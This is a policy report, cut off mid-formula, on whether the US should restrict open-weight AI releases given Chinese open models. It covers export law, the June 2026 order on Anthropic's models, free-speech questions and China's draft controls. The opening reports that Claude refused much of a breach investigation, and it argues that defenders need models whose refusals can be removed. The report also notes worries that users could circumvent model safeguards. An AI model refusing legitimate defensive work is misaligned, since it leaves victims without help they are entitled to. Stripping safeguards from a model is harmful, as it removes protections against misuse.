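
The clearest case of Americans needing a Chinese model came after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's investigators analyzed the attack with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they could run themselves, after Claude refused much of the work.

The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model whose refusals they can avoid or remove. A company in an emergency may not have time to persuade the provider of a hosted model that it is the victim. The investigators could also use GLM-5.2 without permission from anyone in China, which supports the view that a downloaded model leaves its user in control.

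This case does not show that the investigators needed a Chinese model. They used the one that suited them, and an American open model of similar ability might have worked just as well. Anthropic could also have solved the problem without publishing weights, by giving verified security teams a version of Claude with fewer restrictions. A single case is also weak evidence of how often defenders run into such refusals.

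Attackers benefit from the same freedom. In September and October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Neither incident shows whether open models help defenders more than attackers, and both groups could have used an American alternative to GLM-5.2.

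### How good would an American open model have to be?

An American open model can reduce dependence on Chinese models without outperforming all of them. Anysphere is considering giving up Chinese models even though its best-known product is built on one, and scientists outside China already choose other open models more often. Many American companies would probably accept a slightly weaker model in exchange for less political trouble. Foreign customers may be less willing, since some worry about Washington as much as Beijing.

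A rule that blocked only American models stronger than the best Chinese open ones would still let Amazon publish a model as good as K3.1 Pro, giving Cursor a safe alternative. But American developers could never take the lead in open models, and companies that care only about quality and price would have little reason to switch from Chinese ones. Each American improvement would also have to wait until Moonshot or another Chinese lab had published something comparable.

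A ban on all American releases would be much worse for dependence on Chinese models. Companies that need downloadable weights would have only Chinese models, a few European ones, and American models that had already been released. Those American models would still run, but companies could not count on getting better ones.

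## Could the US government restrict a release?

The Commerce Department could probably stop an American company from publishing a model's weights, but it would have to act before the weights go online and would probably have to change its export rules first. As of December 2026, no general federal rule requires a developer to ask permission before publishing weights. The White House's framework for reviewing new models is voluntary, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models. A mandatory rule would face a First Amendment challenge whose outcome is uncertain.

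### Why export controls don't cover published weights

Most controls on commercial technology come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR cover software and technical information as well as goods. They also cover "deemed exports," which happen when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States.

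The Export Administration Regulations do not cover anything "published." *§ 734.7 Published*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats unclassified software or technology as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination," and posting it on a public website is enough. OpenAI has already put gpt-oss online, so anyone can send it to Beijing without a license.

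Under this definition, a developer that tries to screen out Chinese users could take on legal duties that it would avoid by releasing the weights to everyone. Suppose Amazon offered its next model only to people who proved they weren't in China and promised not to pass the file on. The weights would probably not count as published, so the export rules would apply to Amazon's foreign downloads.

The reason for the exclusion is mostly practical. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) removed some public encryption software from the EAR, reasoning that anyone can download it anyway. The weakness of this approach, as Zeitouni (2022) points out in a law journal note on open-source software, is that regulators in effect treat public software as harmless to national security, whatever a particular program can do.

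There are two exceptions. Some published encryption software is still controlled, and so are files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Commerce added the gun exception in 2020, after years of lawsuits over printable firearms. It could add a third exception for model weights, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 would let it do so without asking for public comment first.

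### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government issued its first export control written specifically for model weights in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with chips, but it also added ECCN 4E091 to the list of controlled items. This category covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.

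BIS used computing as a rough stand-in for ability, and its notes explain how to count it. For each token of training data, a model with N weights needs about 2N operations to make a prediction and 4N more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on D tokens therefore takes

6 × N × D operations

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

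BIS also anticipated distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to count the computing that went into that closed model too, so even a small model could exceed the threshold.

Exporting weights above the threshold to any country would have required a license. BIS would normally have refused one except for the 18 allies on its list. Companies based in those countries could have received the weights without a license if they met security conditions. The control also covered closed models that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology. It did not restrict hosted access, so foreign customers could have kept using Claude or ChatGPT.

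Open-weight models were exempt because the rule followed the existing definition of "published." The exemption had no upper limit, so a company could have trained a model with ten times the threshold amount of computing and posted it without a license.

People who adapted open models were exempt too, unless they added a great deal of training. The limit is 2 × 10^25 operations in BIS's explanation of the rule but 2.5 × 10^25 in the text of the control. In both, the limit is 25 percent of the original model's training operations if that is higher. A startup that fine-tuned a 100-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens would use 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a three-thousandth of the lower limit.

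A further exemption was meant to cover closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal such a model when a better one was free. Here too the control differed from the explanation, because it was based on training computation rather than how powerful the models were. It exempted a closed model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open model using published methods. An inefficient developer could therefore have needed a license for a closed model that was worse than the best open one. The best open model could come from any country, including China.

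BIS gave several reasons for leaving open weights alone:

- It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones.
- Open weights let small research groups study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products that the large labs lack the expertise to make, such as translation tools.
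- Governments and independent researchers could examine open models for risks.

BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and, citing the NTIA review, promised to continue monitoring. This judgment was almost entirely about the models that existed in January 2025. A later administration could accept the reasoning and still decide to control a much stronger open model.

The rule never had any practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation," burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations. None of these complaints was about open-weight models, which the rule had exempted.

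In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement, because Commerce had not completed the steps to remove it (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, formally repealed the rule.

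### Two bills in Congress

The ENFORCE Act would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to restrict AI exports, but would not itself have banned any. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in May 2024 with members of both parties. Commerce could have required licenses for exporting AI systems that endangered national security and for Americans helping foreigners build them. The sponsors wanted to protect future controls from legal challenges, which were especially likely for controls on models that anyone could download. The committee approved the bill that month, but the full House never voted on it, and it expired in January 2025.

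Senator Hawley's bill of January 2025 goes much further. It would ban AI exports to China outright. Posting a model publicly also makes it available in China, so a court could read the ban as covering every American open-weight release. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The June 2026 order

The government's most forceful use of export controls on AI models required no new rule or law. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies an individual company that it needs a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter covered any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. According to Fortune (2026), this included foreign citizens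 in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Reuters reported that Lutnick was worried about use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to Kim (2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had also warned that users might get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the concern, according to The Express Tribune (2026, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

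Anthropic shut off both models worldwide, for Americans as well, until Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, after 18 days.

### Could a letter stop a planned open release?

A letter from the government could probably delay a planned release, but under the current rules the developer would have a good legal argument for ignoring it. No court has decided the question.

In one respect, Commerce would have a stronger case than it did in June, because people who download a model receive its weights, while users of hosted Fable did not. The weights would also still be subject to the EAR when the letter arrived, because they are unpublished until the developer posts them.

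The developer would reply that posting the weights is itself publication, which the EAR do not cover. An official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) supports this view. In it, a scientist asks whether sending a paper on controlled research to a foreign journal requires a license, and the answer is no, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question." If that is still the right reading, a letter issued under the EAR cannot require a license for a public posting.

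The Diffusion Rule partly supports each side. BIS described its exemption for open weights as its general practice, which suggests that publication was already outside the controls. But it wrote that it was not "today" imposing controls on open models, as though it could do so later.

The developer's argument seems stronger, but few companies would want to test it. A willful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a large developer also depends on the government for contracts and other licenses. Amazon would more likely postpone a release and negotiate than post the weights and risk prosecution. Commerce could also settle the matter by making an exception for weights, as it does for encryption and gun files.

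### Are weights speech?

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints," which block speech before it happens. If model weights are speech, requiring a license to publish them would be a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government controlled exports of strong encryption software much as it controlled exports of weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The majority found that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain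 ideas to one another. It also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licenses, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court.

The Bernstein ruling gives open-weight developers only limited support. The panel confined it to source code and did not decide the status of object code, the version a machine runs. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a decision. The case therefore set no binding precedent, even in California and Washington State, where most of the leading American developers are based.

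The other case did produce a lasting precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In 2000 the federal appeals court for his region held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it held that the government can regulate code more easily than ordinary speech, because code makes computers do things. The government must still show that the harm it wants to prevent is real and that its rule will reduce that harm "in a direct and material way."

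Courts can accept that code is speech and still forbid someone to post it. In 2001 another appeals court did so when it upheld an order against a website that had published a program for unlocking DVDs.

Weights are harder to classify than source code. The main arguments for treating them as speech are these:

- A developer who publishes weights is sharing the result of its research, and other researchers study them to learn how models work.
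- The Supreme Court has said that creating and sharing information is speech, and weights are numbers that hold a great deal of information.
- People use models to write and to find things out, so restricting models may restrict the speech that depends on them.

On the other side, an algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training, and nobody can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads source code. Most people download weights to run them, so on the reasoning in Bernstein's case, weights look more like object code. Researchers who study weights are a counterexample, but they are a small share of downloaders.

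A court would probably give weights less protection than source code, if it protected them at all. The developer's technical report and source code would have a much stronger claim to protection. A rule on weights alone would therefore be easier to defend than one that also stopped a company from explaining how it built the model.

### Would slowing China be a good enough reason?

Under the test from Junger's case, the government's chances would depend heavily on which model it wanted to block. If it tried to block a model like Ergo, the developer could point out that Chinese labs can already download K3.1 Pro, so the government would struggle to show that its rule directly reduced any harm. It would have a better case for blocking the publication of Fable 5.2, because no Chinese lab had anything as good in early December 2026.

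Judges often defer to the government on national security, and Congress has stated in export law that American leadership in technology is part of national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices applied a test similar to the one in Junger's case and relied on the government's judgment about what China might do with Americans' data.

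But the TikTok law targeted a foreign company's control of an app. A limit on releases would stop an American company from sharing its work with other Americans, because a public file cannot be kept from China alone. The developer could argue that this restricts far more speech than necessary. The government might find it easier to defend a limit meant to prevent misuse than one meant to slow China, since Americans could misuse a dangerous model too.

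### Safeguards for a licensing system

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This makes sense for a government that wants its rule to survive, because courts could strike down the whole system if they decide that weights are speech and the protections are missing. The government would lose little by including them, even if courts later decide that weights are not speech.

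The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Applied to weights, they would work roughly like this:

1. Commerce would have to decide within a short, fixed time.
2. If it wanted to block the release, it would have to go to court and prove its case, instead of leaving the developer to sue.
3. The court would have to rule quickly.

The rule would also need clear criteria, so that officials could not refuse a license for any reason they liked. A letter like the one Anthropic received would meet almost none of these requirements. Anthropic said it got no specific explanation. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relies on the company's description of it. Export law exempts Commerce from the usual court review of agency decisions,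 so a developer's court challenge would have to rest mainly on the Constitution.

### Where a restriction could be enforced

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints," because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A chokepoint is where a few companies handle something that everyone else needs. The obvious candidates are the developer, the sites that host models, and the companies that supply computing power.

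The developer is by far the best place to stop a release. Only a few American companies can train a model near the frontier, and the government knows who they are. None of them could easily publish such a model in secret, and all have a lot to lose by breaking the law. But the control has to hold perfectly until the developer or the government decides to lift it. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download.

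Hosting sites are a much weaker chokepoint. Hugging Face is an American company, so the government could order it to take down a model that someone had posted illegally. But the order would have to arrive very quickly, because the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 take about 21 minutes to download over the 10-gigabit connection a large lab would have. The lab could then put a copy on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, where an American order has no force. People could also share the file directly with one another, with no central site to shut down.

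A takedown could still make a model harder for ordinary users to find. Most of those users would be Americans or citizens of friendly countries, while Moonshot or the Chinese military would need only one copy.

Restricting computing suppliers is more promising, because a Chinese lab that has the weights still needs chips to run them. The government could stop American cloud companies from running a particular model for Chinese customers. The November 2026 license requirement for overseas data centers is broader because it is not limited to particular models. Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license to continue. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that shops and social media use, but not the training of advanced models.

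This control works as well on a downloaded copy of Ergo as on a Chinese model, and it does not require limiting what Americans publish. It would do less against a lab that has enough chips of its own or needs only modest computing power. Still, after a release, the government can do more to slow Chinese labs by controlling chips than by trying to track down copies of the weights.

The Diffusion Rule would also have imposed duties on cloud companies. BIS warned them to ask questions when the American branch of a company from outside the 18 allied countries wanted to train a model above the threshold. The customer might send the finished weights to its home country, and the cloud company could be held partly responsible for an illegal export.

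### Who would pay for compliance

BIS expected the entire Diffusion Rule, including its chip controls, to add about 800 license applications and other filings. It estimated that submitting an application through its system takes 29.6 minutes, so even if all 800 were applications, they would take only about 395 hours. This estimate covers filling in forms, but not lawyers, security measures or the wait for an answer. The wait would matter much more than the paperwork to a developer whose model loses its value within months.

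For universities, the biggest burden would be the rules on foreign citizens. Many graduate students in American computer science are not US citizens, and letting one of them work with controlled weights could count as an export. BIS saw this problem in 2025 and exempted people employed by organizations based in the United States or an allied country. The June 2026 letter had no such exemption. A research group with controlled weights might have to apply for a license for each foreign member or keep them from working with the model.

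Businesses would face a similar task. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. Google or Amazon can afford a department to run such checks, but a startup with ten employees probably can't.

Most startups would never apply for a license to publish, because they adapt other companies' models instead of training their own. They would lose the models that Amazon or Nvidia could no longer release. The burden of applying would fall on the few startups that train large models, such as Reflection AI, which has promised to publish frontier weights. With a fixed threshold like the one in the Diffusion Rule, Reflection AI would at least know before it started training whether it would need a license.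 If Commerce relied on letters instead, the company could spend most of its $2 billion on a model and learn only in the week of the release that it could not publish the weights.

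## Will China keep releasing its best models?

Chinese companies will probably keep publishing strong models in 2027, but they may hold back more of their best ones. The Chinese government is also writing rules that would let it block a release. This matters to Washington because Chinese substitutes are the main reason withholding American weights would achieve little. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals stopped publishing, restricting American releases would slow Chinese labs more, but allowing those releases would also win over more of the world's developers.

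### Why the companies publish

An open release can make a little-known lab famous. Webster thinks other Chinese startups learned from the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 that publishing weights helps them find investors and recruits. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at the labs also want the respect of their peers abroad, and many believe that an active community of outside developers speeds up progress, including their own lab's.

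Open weights also let companies that distrust China use Chinese models. A German bank that would never send its customers' data to China can still run a Chinese model on its own machines.

The shortage of chips is another reason for Chinese companies to release their models openly. It forced Moonshot to turn away new subscribers after it launched K3. When other companies run the model, Moonshot gets users without supplying the computing, and it can keep more of its own chips for training.

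Competition also pushed Chinese companies to release their weights. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent advocates of closed models, but Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Licenses loosened too. DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3 in December 2024 but released R1 a month later under the MIT License, which allows almost any use.

Chinese companies can still choose to keep their best models private. Alibaba has a large cloud business through which it can sell access to its models, so it gives up more income by publishing them than a lab without one. A lab that is already famous gains less from another free release. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April report by the newsletter ChinaTalk that some Chinese labs had begun keeping their newest weights private. ChinaTalk expected that labs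 would eventually be unable to afford to give away models that are expensive to train.

### Kimi K3's license and Qwen4-Max

Moonshot addresses that problem by publishing the weights and charging the companies that resell them. Under its July 2025 license for K2, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue only had to display the name "Kimi K2."

Willison points out that Moonshot went further with K3, replacing the label with a negotiated agreement for large companies that sell access to models. Moonshot also cut the revenue threshold from the equivalent of $240 million a year to $20 million. A retailer running K3 for its own customer support does not need an agreement.

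On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, most of the seven companies offering the model on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The license may have discouraged them from undercutting Moonshot, or K3 may be expensive to run. Either way, the stricter terms are poor evidence that Moonshot is about to stop publishing weights. If the terms bring in money, they make the next release easier to afford. Moonshot also published K3.1 Pro's weights three months later.

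Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without publishing the weights, and claimed that it rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. This continues an existing practice, since Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed too, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, while publishing many others. It would be stronger evidence of a move away from open weights if Alibaba also stopped publishing the smaller Qwen models that most people adapt.

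DeepSeek may face the same pressure. It reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from investors including the internet company Tencent, and investors in a round that large usually want revenue.

### What Beijing wants

The Chinese state has its own reasons to favor open weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes its support as a response to weakness. China has much less computing power than the United States, and leading Chinese AI founders think this leaves the country about two years behind. Open models partly make up for the shortage and give Chinese chipmakers models to design their chips for. Webster adds that open models can build goodwill abroad, bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the prices of the American companies that chip controls protect. Lawfare, like Sharma, describes this as a repeat of China's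 telecommunications exports.

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster shows that some observers were wrong to take this as a promise. The second of Xi's four views on AI was to "ensure security and controllability," and he also called for better measures against losing control of AI. The phrase about open source dates from China's 2017 AI plan, written before large language models existed. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI puts equal emphasis on development and security. Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them.

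Reuters reported on July 7 that China's Commerce Ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington security think tank.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents armed with uncensored models will lead Beijing to restrict releases, as Western commentators often expect. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to pass several identity checks on closely watched platforms, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger, but that Beijing evidently did not see enough danger of them in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3. British and American testers found K3 far behind the best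 American models at hacking, which fits his explanation. Beijing will therefore face a harder decision when a Chinese lab wants to publish a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

### The October draft

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the full draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 others. It also reports that the Commerce Ministry called the draft routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

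The details for large models come from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, the account listed three thresholds:

- more than 10^26 operations in training, the same figure as in the American AI Diffusion Rule
- more than 2 trillion weights
- ability that ranks among the top ten models in the world

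K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the second threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is under it, but a model of that size could still meet the third. Because the third threshold moves with the frontier, China's best model would nearly always need permission, however small or cheap it is. The ministries would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict models of any size trained on "important data."

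AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. Washington, by contrast, cut foreigners off from hosted Fable in June. Under the Chinese draft, Alibaba could sell Qwen4-Max abroad as a service without a license but might need one to publish the weights. That would give companies a small extra reason not to publish weights, though the Commerce Ministry promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Anything already public would be exempt, so K3 would remain available.

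EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China's proposed limits include a ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code and restrictions on technology that finds software flaws. A strong general coding model can do some of both, so officials would probably have wide discretion in applying the rules. CNAS worries that officials lack reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities and will misjudge some models.

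Companies have had to register certain exports since the day of the announcement, but so far this has not stopped the releases. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish their models and license them abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports that the account also argued that the ministry had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would. A state-linked account would be expected to write this, but Moonshot's behavior supports it. On November 4, nineteen days after registration began, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which was well over the size threshold and the strongest model China had made public.

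Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. A column in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), took the milder view that Beijing was showing it could stop open releases but was not yet doing so. The milder view fits the releases since then better. It also fits the system Cheung and Wang had described in August, in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Public comments closed on November 15, and the final rules still appeared to be pending in early December.

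### Four combinations

In the table, a country is "open" if its companies may publish models close to their best, and "closed" if they offer new strong models only as hosted services. Weights that are already public stay public in every case.

| China | United States | Who supplies developers who want weights | What Chinese companies gain from American weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Chinese labs, with American companies close behind | A few special strengths, such as Ergo's in coding |
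| Open | Closed | Chinese labs and a few European ones | Nothing new, but they lose little |
| Closed | Open | American companies, with some European competition | Much more, above all for smaller labs |
| Closed | Closed | European developers, and everyone's aging older models | Nothing new |

The first row describes December 2026, when developers in Nairobi and Shenzhen alike can choose between K3.1 Pro and Ergo.

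The second row is the worst for American influence, because foreign developers would have to rely almost entirely on China for open models. If Beijing then closed its models as well, American companies that had given up on open models would need months to fill the gap.

If China stopped releasing its best models while the United States kept releasing its own, the arguments both for and against restricting US releases would change. Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026) that if China chooses to guard its technological advantage, America should spread its own technology until the world relies on it. Amazon would find it far easier to win over developers if they couldn't download the next Kimi.

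But those American weights would also be more useful in China. A startup in Hangzhou that can now build on K3.1 Pro would have to build on Ergo's successor or train its own model. In the earlier invented example, withholding American weights delays a Chinese lab by 0.8 months when Chinese open models are available and by two months when they aren't.

Two things could keep that number down. First, Beijing might let Chinese companies share weights with one another while barring exports, as the top tier in Cheung and Wang's scheme seems to allow. Smaller labs would then still have a Chinese substitute, although weights are hard to keep secret when many companies hold them. Second, Moonshot would still have its own unpublished models, so it would learn little from an American release unless that release was better.

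If Chinese labs stopped releasing their best models, the benefit of publishing an American model like Ergo, which trails the best Chinese one, would therefore rise a lot, while the help to China would go mostly to weaker companies. For a model like Fable 5.2, the drawback of publishing would grow as well. At present, if Moonshot catches up and publishes its weights, every other Chinese lab catches up too. If Moonshot kept its weights private, many of those labs would stay behind for longer, unless Anthropic published Fable.

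If both countries stopped releasing their best models, withholding US models would slow Chinese labs the most, since those labs would have only their own training, distillation and whatever they could share or steal. Developers elsewhere would have to rent a hosted model from one of the two powers, rely on European companies such as Mistral, or make do with K3.1 Pro and Ergo as those models aged.

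### Would an American limit push China toward closing?

Nobody knows, because the United States has never restricted open releases. The closest precedent is the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which concerned hosted models, and people have cited it as evidence for both answers.

Lawfare argues that the order helps open developers elsewhere. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License and advertised "borderless access." A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, and Japan's Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Lawfare calls all three deliberate responses to the order. They may have been, but Z.ai cannot have trained a model with 753 billion weights overnight. The order could have changed the release date and the marketing, but it cannot have prompted Z.ai to build the model and probably didn't prompt it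 to publish the model either.

FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, says the export limits Beijing was considering in July mirrored the American order. Reuters reported on the limits 25 days after that order. Perhaps Chinese officials copied the Americans, or felt freer to act once Washington had. But both governments were also worried about what models like Mythos could do to computer networks, and Beijing might have held the same meetings without the American order.

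How an American limit would affect Chinese releases is conjecture. It would leave Chinese labs as almost the only source of strong open models, so a government that values foreign dependence on those models would have more to lose by stopping their release. The labs might still want to close their models, since customers with few alternatives will accept higher prices and stricter licenses. But they would also still have to compete with one another, and Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek probably did more than any American company to push Baidu into releasing model weights. An American limit would therefore probably make Chinese closure slightly less likely in the short run, though it would matter much less than how well the next Chinese models can hack.

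## What policies lie between a ban and unrestricted release?

The United States could attach conditions to open-weight releases, and six designs come up most often. A fixed delay and a threshold tied to the best foreign open model would slow Chinese developers the most, but either would probably gain only about three months, even for a model like Claude Fable 5.2.

| Policy | Delay for Chinese developers | Cost to American users | Enforceability |
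|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only models no stronger than the best foreign open one | About three months for a model like Fable 5.2, none for most others | Low now, high if China stops publishing | Good before release, but scores are disputable |
| Wait a fixed time between hosted launch and weights | At most the length of the wait, usually less | High for anyone who needs weights | Good before release |
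| Trade antitrust protection for scheduled releases | Unclear, because the two halves work against each other | None, since they would get more models | Depends on labs accepting the deal |
| Test open and closed models alike | About a month, or indefinite if a model fails | Low for most, since weaker models would be exempt | Good before release, poor afterward |
| Leave hazardous material out of training | Almost none | Some lost knowledge in biology and security | Hard to check except by testing the model |
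| Exclude named users by license | Very little | Legal checks and fewer permitted uses | Only where a court can reach the user |

### A threshold that moves with Chinese models

A moving threshold would allow American companies to publish any model no stronger than the best foreign open one. A Chinese lab would gain little from such a model, because it could already download something as good. The AI Diffusion Rule used a similar comparison to exempt weaker closed models.

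Thinking Machines already applies a version of this test to itself, though to prevent misuse rather than to slow China. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company released Inkling after concluding that the weights were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it can be customized, would make harmful abilities easier to use. A threshold based on one overall score would miss these differences.

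Scores on the Intelligence Index show how a legal threshold might have worked in the autumn of 2026. On October 28, the best open-weight models were Chinese and scored 32. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, which would have raised the limit from 32 to 46.

| American model's score | October 28 (limit 32) | November 4 (limit 46) |
|---|---|---|
| 31, like Inkling 2 Small | May publish | May publish |
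| 40, an invented model | Must wait | May publish |
| 57, like GPT-6 Astra | Must wait | Must wait |

The developer of the invented model would have waited a week. If it then improved the model to 48, it would have had to wait again until a Chinese lab published something better than K3.1 Pro.

The result also depends on which version of the index is used. The older version put K3.1 Pro slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI could have published Astra's weights as soon as K3.1 Pro's appeared. Under the new version, Astra was 11 points over the limit.

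Regulators would face the same problem with competing measures. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models, at about a fifth of the price. CAISI judged it about six months behind them. In June, a regulator who believed R Street would have let American labs release almost any model, while one who believed CAISI would have blocked the release of any model from the previous six months that beat GLM-5.2.

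A regulator could allow the release of an American model only if it is no stronger than Chinese models on any important test. That rule would have blocked Amazon's Ergo, which trails K3.1 Pro overall but beats it on Amazon's private coding tasks. A rule based only on the overall score would have allowed Ergo's release, and Chinese labs might have learned from its coding ability. NTIA warned in 2024 that restrictions based on specific benchmarks may miss some key risks, although it thought targeted limits would have smaller drawbacks than broad ones.

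The most serious weakness is that Chinese developers would set the limit. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, American open models would be held at K3.1 Pro's level while Chinese companies kept improving theirs in private. Washington could also count hosted Chinese models when setting the limit, since it can test them, but it couldn't test a model that the Chinese military keeps to itself.

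### A fixed delay before publication

A fixed delay would let a company offer a model as a hosted service immediately but make it wait, perhaps six months, before publishing the weights. The delays developers have chosen voluntarily vary widely. According to Commey, OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, while Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3. Meta released Llama 3.1's weights the day it announced the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

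Thinking Machines favors staged access, in which a few users get the hosted model first, then the public does, and eventually anyone can download the weights. Before the weights are released, customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines argues that this gives users much of the benefit of open weights while the developer can still monitor them and cut them off. It sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. It thinks each step should depend on evidence about the model and on how well prepared defenders are, rather than on a fixed timetable.

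Preparing defenders is the usual purpose of a delay. The developer gives the model to selected people, such as the maintainers of widely used software, so that they can fix flaws before attackers can use it to find them. Commey calculates how often this works. Suppose defenders finish their protections at a rate of μ per year, an adversary finds a substitute at a rate of λ, and the public release comes after τ years. The chance that the defenders finish before both the adversary's substitute and the public release is

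μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the defenders' chance of beating the adversary if they had unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one defender finishes before the public release.

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), the adversary needs three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year. The chance of success is

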